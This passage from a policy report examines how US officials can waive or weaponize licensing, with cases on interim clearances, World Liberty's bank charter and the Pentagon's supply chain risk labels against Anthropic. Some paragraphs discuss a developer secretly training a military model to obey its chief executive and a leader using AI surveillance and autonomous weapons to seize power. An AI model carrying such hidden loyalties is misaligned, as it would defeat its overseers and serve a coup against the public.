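Better applications could shorten the queue instead. An AI system that caught the paperwork mistakes that delay many facility clearances would spare both DCSA and the company a round of corrections. According to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, a good application and prompt answers from the applicant let the agency reliably review a license renewal in under 14,000 staff hours, which is still about seven years of work for one person.

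So the number of experienced reviewers limits how much time AI drafting can save. The NRC is losing staff faster than normal, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. One of its commissioners told Congress that the agency had lost its most senior people. In Dave and colleagues' model, reviewers get through three of the hardest questions a day and need 84 days for the main batch. If two such applications reached the same reviewers at once, the two batches would take 168 days, however quickly AI had written the applications.

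## Can the government waive these requirements for some companies and use them against others?

Officials can do both. For most licenses, they can decide how fast to review an application, which conditions to waive, whom to clear and whom to shut out. Licensing is therefore a weak check on an insider whose friends run the agencies, and those friends can also use it against his competitors. Courts limit this power mostly when a company that the government has harmed sues. When an agency does a company a favor, there may be nobody with a reason or the right to sue.

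### Clearances before the investigation is finished

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered immediate security clearances for some new White House staff whose background investigations weren't complete, blaming a backlog of cases. Orpett (2025) explains in *Presidential Action on Security Clearance for White House Employees* that the White House Counsel, the president's official lawyer, would choose who received them. These interim clearances lasted up to six months and covered Top Secret information and intelligence sources. The counsel could revoke them at his discretion, according to Akin's *Memorandum To Resolve The Backlog Of Security Clearances* (2025).

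CNN reported that Trump had helped cause the backlog, and that national security lawyers called the move unusual, if not unprecedented (Perez, Cohen and Lillis). The same day, Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 people who had signed a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop (Defense One, 2025).

*Memorandum To Resolve the Backlog of Security Clearances* (Federal Register, 2025) covers staff of the Executive Office of the President, not contractors. It wouldn't get an AI developer a facility clearance, but an AI executive who took a White House job could be put on the White House counsel's list for clearance. The facility clearance system rests on an executive order, so a president could probably make an exception for a favored company too.

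### Finishing before January 2029

The bank applicants in the rush that Michele Alt described to Stewart want to finish before Trump's term ends in January 2029, because they expect the next administration to be less welcoming. Matthew Bisanz estimates that the process takes 18 to 20 months, so a company would have to apply by the middle of 2027 to be reasonably sure of finishing in time.

Alt and Bisanz say some companies that had conditional approval when President Biden took office in January 2021 never got final approval. This is why applicants want final approval, not just conditional approval. These cases don't prove the new officials were hostile to the companies, since a company can also fail to raise its capital or meet other conditions.

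A developer that gets its charter from friendly officials can usually keep it after they leave, because an agency needs legal grounds to revoke a charter. A few years of favorable treatment can therefore give a company a lasting advantage.

### The president's family applies for a bank

Trump co-founded World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. An affiliate of Trump and some of his relatives reportedly owns 38 percent of it, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World Liberty Trust Company Secures Preliminary Conditional Approval*. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to buy 49 percent for $500 million. The buyers signed four days before Trump's inauguration.

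On January 5, 2026, World Liberty applied to the OCC for a trust bank charter. World Liberty Trust Company's *Application to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2026) requested standard rather than expedited review. The bank would issue and manage USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, and hold digital assets for clients.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the OCC to delay its review of World Liberty's bank charter application until Trump and his family sold their stakes in the company. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller, refused on January 23 (Varona, 2026, *OCC Won't Delay Trump Family-Tied Co. Bank Charter Review*). He said the process would be "apolitical and nonpartisan" (CoinGape, *Trump's World Liberty Bank Charter Advances as OCC Rejects Senator Warren Criticism*). Warren called the review a sham and pointed out that Gould serves at the president's pleasure. The president can remove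 a Comptroller before the five-year term ends, but must give the Senate his reasons.

The OCC granted conditional approval on August 14. According to Banking Exchange's *Trump-Backed Crypto Venture Wins Conditional Bank Approval*, the bank must keep at least $20 million in capital, set up internal audit controls, tell the OCC about major changes to its business plan and pass a final examination. It still needed final approval when American Banker's *Trump-linked crypto firm gets OCC nod for trust bank charter* reported the decision.

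The public record doesn't show that the OCC bent its rules for World Liberty, which waited 221 days for a first decision, compared with 123 for Catena. Many other digital-asset companies have received trust charters since late 2025 (Ledger Insights, *OCC grants World Liberty Trust a preliminary trust charter, with notable smallprint*), so the OCC might well have approved the same application from a company without connections.

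It is harder to believe that the OCC would have refused if it had found a serious problem. Before the decision, two former OCC employees told the news outlet NOTUS that they expected approval. One called a rejection "inconceivable", according to MEXC's summary. An AI developer partly owned by a president's family would probably have the same advantage, even if nobody in the White House called the agency.

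### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In its dispute with Anthropic, the government used its discretion to shut the company out. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out most of the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Before the dispute, Anthropic was a trusted supplier. DCSA had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, almost twice the nine and a half months expected from average processing times. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used Claude.

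That fall the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

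Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with the company. Among the licensing agencies that complied, the NRC denied a request to use Claude the next day, and the SEC told staff to remove it. The Pentagon gave itself six months to switch, and it used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after its talks with the company had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

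### Two labels and two rulings

The Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3 under two laws, which Anthropic (2026) identifies in a court brief as 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic had to challenge the use of each law in a different court, and the results conflict.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What the label bars | Anthropic's products in purchases for national security systems | Anthropic's products in work for the Pentagon |
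| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | Blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Neither label was as broad as Hegseth's announcement. Lin found that Section 3252 does not let the Pentagon ban contractors from doing unrelated business with a company or stop other agencies from using its products.

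Before applying the Section 3252 label, the secretary must consult relevant officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Pentagon's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Neither the memo nor the letters to Congress described any less intrusive measures. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

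Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond before acting. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which involves sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The Pentagon could still buy AI from other companies.

The D.C. Circuit, which considered the other law, took a different view of the risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorized. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but held that its motives didn't matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

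By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model already in military use. The court relied instead on the company's control over training and updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk the law covers (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

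On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The argument has some force, since every AI developer controls how its models behave. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

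On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two in the court record.

The government hasn't crippled Anthropic. The company told Lin's court that if the blocked measures took effect again, its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent. Yet the company went public on November 19 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have given in before the deadline.

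The restrictions in dispute are directly relevant to coups because a head of state who wanted to seize power with AI would need systems that watch citizens and fight without human soldiers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Nothing in the court record suggests that he was planning a coup, but an official who was planning one could use the same labels to get rid of reluctant suppliers.

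### Why give officials discretion at all?

Slow or rigid licensing protects companies that already have licenses. If the OCC took three years over every charter, established banks and AI companies that already owned a chartered bank would face fewer challengers. Members of both parties in Congress have backed faster entry. A housing bill that Stewart describes would have regulators streamline applications for new community banks, test a two-year phase-in of capital requirements and let new banks change their business plans more easily.

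Some waivers also make technical sense, such as the one that excused SpaceX from building cell towers on EchoStar's frequencies. A waiver is more likely to concentrate power when competitors can't get the same treatment, especially if officials don't have to explain their decision. The nuclear deadlines that Trump ordered apply to every applicant, so they help a favored company's rivals too.

In an emergency, officials may have no time for the usual process. A failing bank may need a buyer within days, and a new president needs staff who can read intelligence reports on the first morning. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under Section 4713, partly because it didn't want judges to manage military purchases in wartime, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*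 (2026) reported.

The best argument for a broad power to exclude AI suppliers comes from the danger of secret loyalties. If officials suspected that a developer had trained a military model to obey its chief executive, they would want to remove it before they could prove anything. A law that required proof of bad motives might leave it in place for months. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. (His employer, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank close to Trump.)

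But Anthropic's restrictions, unlike a secret loyalty, were stated openly in a contract. Rules could let officials suspend a suspect model quickly but require them to produce evidence soon afterwards.

### Reasons and courts

Because the Pentagon gave its reasons in a memo, Lin could test them against its earlier dealings with Anthropic, its emails and its changing arguments in court. The OCC and the FCC publish many of their decisions, so a rival can check whether an agency has treated similar companies alike. But much of the evidence stays confidential, and DCSA doesn't publish its clearance decisions.

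Courts can act quickly. On March 26, Lin first blocked the measures against Anthropic, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. But the Section 4713 label was still in force more than eight months after the Pentagon imposed it, and the government needs only one valid label to keep Claude out of military work.

A court also can't step in unless someone with the right to sue brings a case. Anthropic could show that it had lost business because of the government. But if the OCC approves a president's relatives too easily, ordinary citizens generally can't sue over it, and a competing bank would have to prove that the decision injured it. Security clearances are even harder to challenge. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), judges have generally refused to second-guess whether a person deserves one.

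### Can the president fire the people who decide?

Congress set up several licensing agencies as independent commissions. The president chose the commissioners, but the usual understanding was that he could remove them only for a serious reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended that protection on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held 6 to 3 that Congress can't limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, and overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) explains that the ruling also applies to other commissions, including FERC.

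On the same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, it ruled 5 to 4 that Governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit over Trump's attempt to fire her continues. The majority relied on a national tradition of protecting central banking from political interference, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in *Slaughter*, called the combination "half-baked". Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

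| Permission | Who decides | Can the president remove them at will? |
|---|---|---|
| National bank charter | The Comptroller | Yes, but he must give the Senate his reasons |
| Control of a full-service bank | Federal Reserve governors | No |
| Broker or adviser registration | SEC commissioners | Yes |
| Wholesale power sales | FERC commissioners | Yes |
| Spectrum and satellite licenses | FCC commissioners | Yes |
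| Facility clearance | DCSA, part of the Pentagon | It has no independence from the president |

A developer that wants to control a full-service bank therefore has to persuade the officials who are best protected from the president. World Liberty's owners want only a trust bank, so they deal with those officials much less.

Commissions still have several members, and any of them can publish a dissent, but a commissioner who votes against a president's ally now risks losing the job. Some decisions are also made without a commission vote, as when FCC staff approved the EchoStar sale. Even protection from removal did not always stop agencies from following the president. The SEC and the NRC acted on Trump's order against Anthropic four months before *Slaughter*, although choosing office software is a much smaller matter than granting a license.

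### What Congress can do

Congress can hold hearings, refuse to confirm nominees, cut an agency's budget or change the law. Its committees received the Pentagon's letters about Anthropic, but a court blocked the Section 3252 label. Warren could demand a delay in World Liberty's case, but a single senator can't force the OCC to grant one.

Congress could close particular gaps with new laws. It could have a panel of career officials decide applications from companies that the president's family partly owns. It could require agencies to report every waiver that a leading AI developer receives, or require the Pentagon to provide evidence within 30 days of excluding a supplier in an emergency. A president who benefited from the current rules could veto any of these laws, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.
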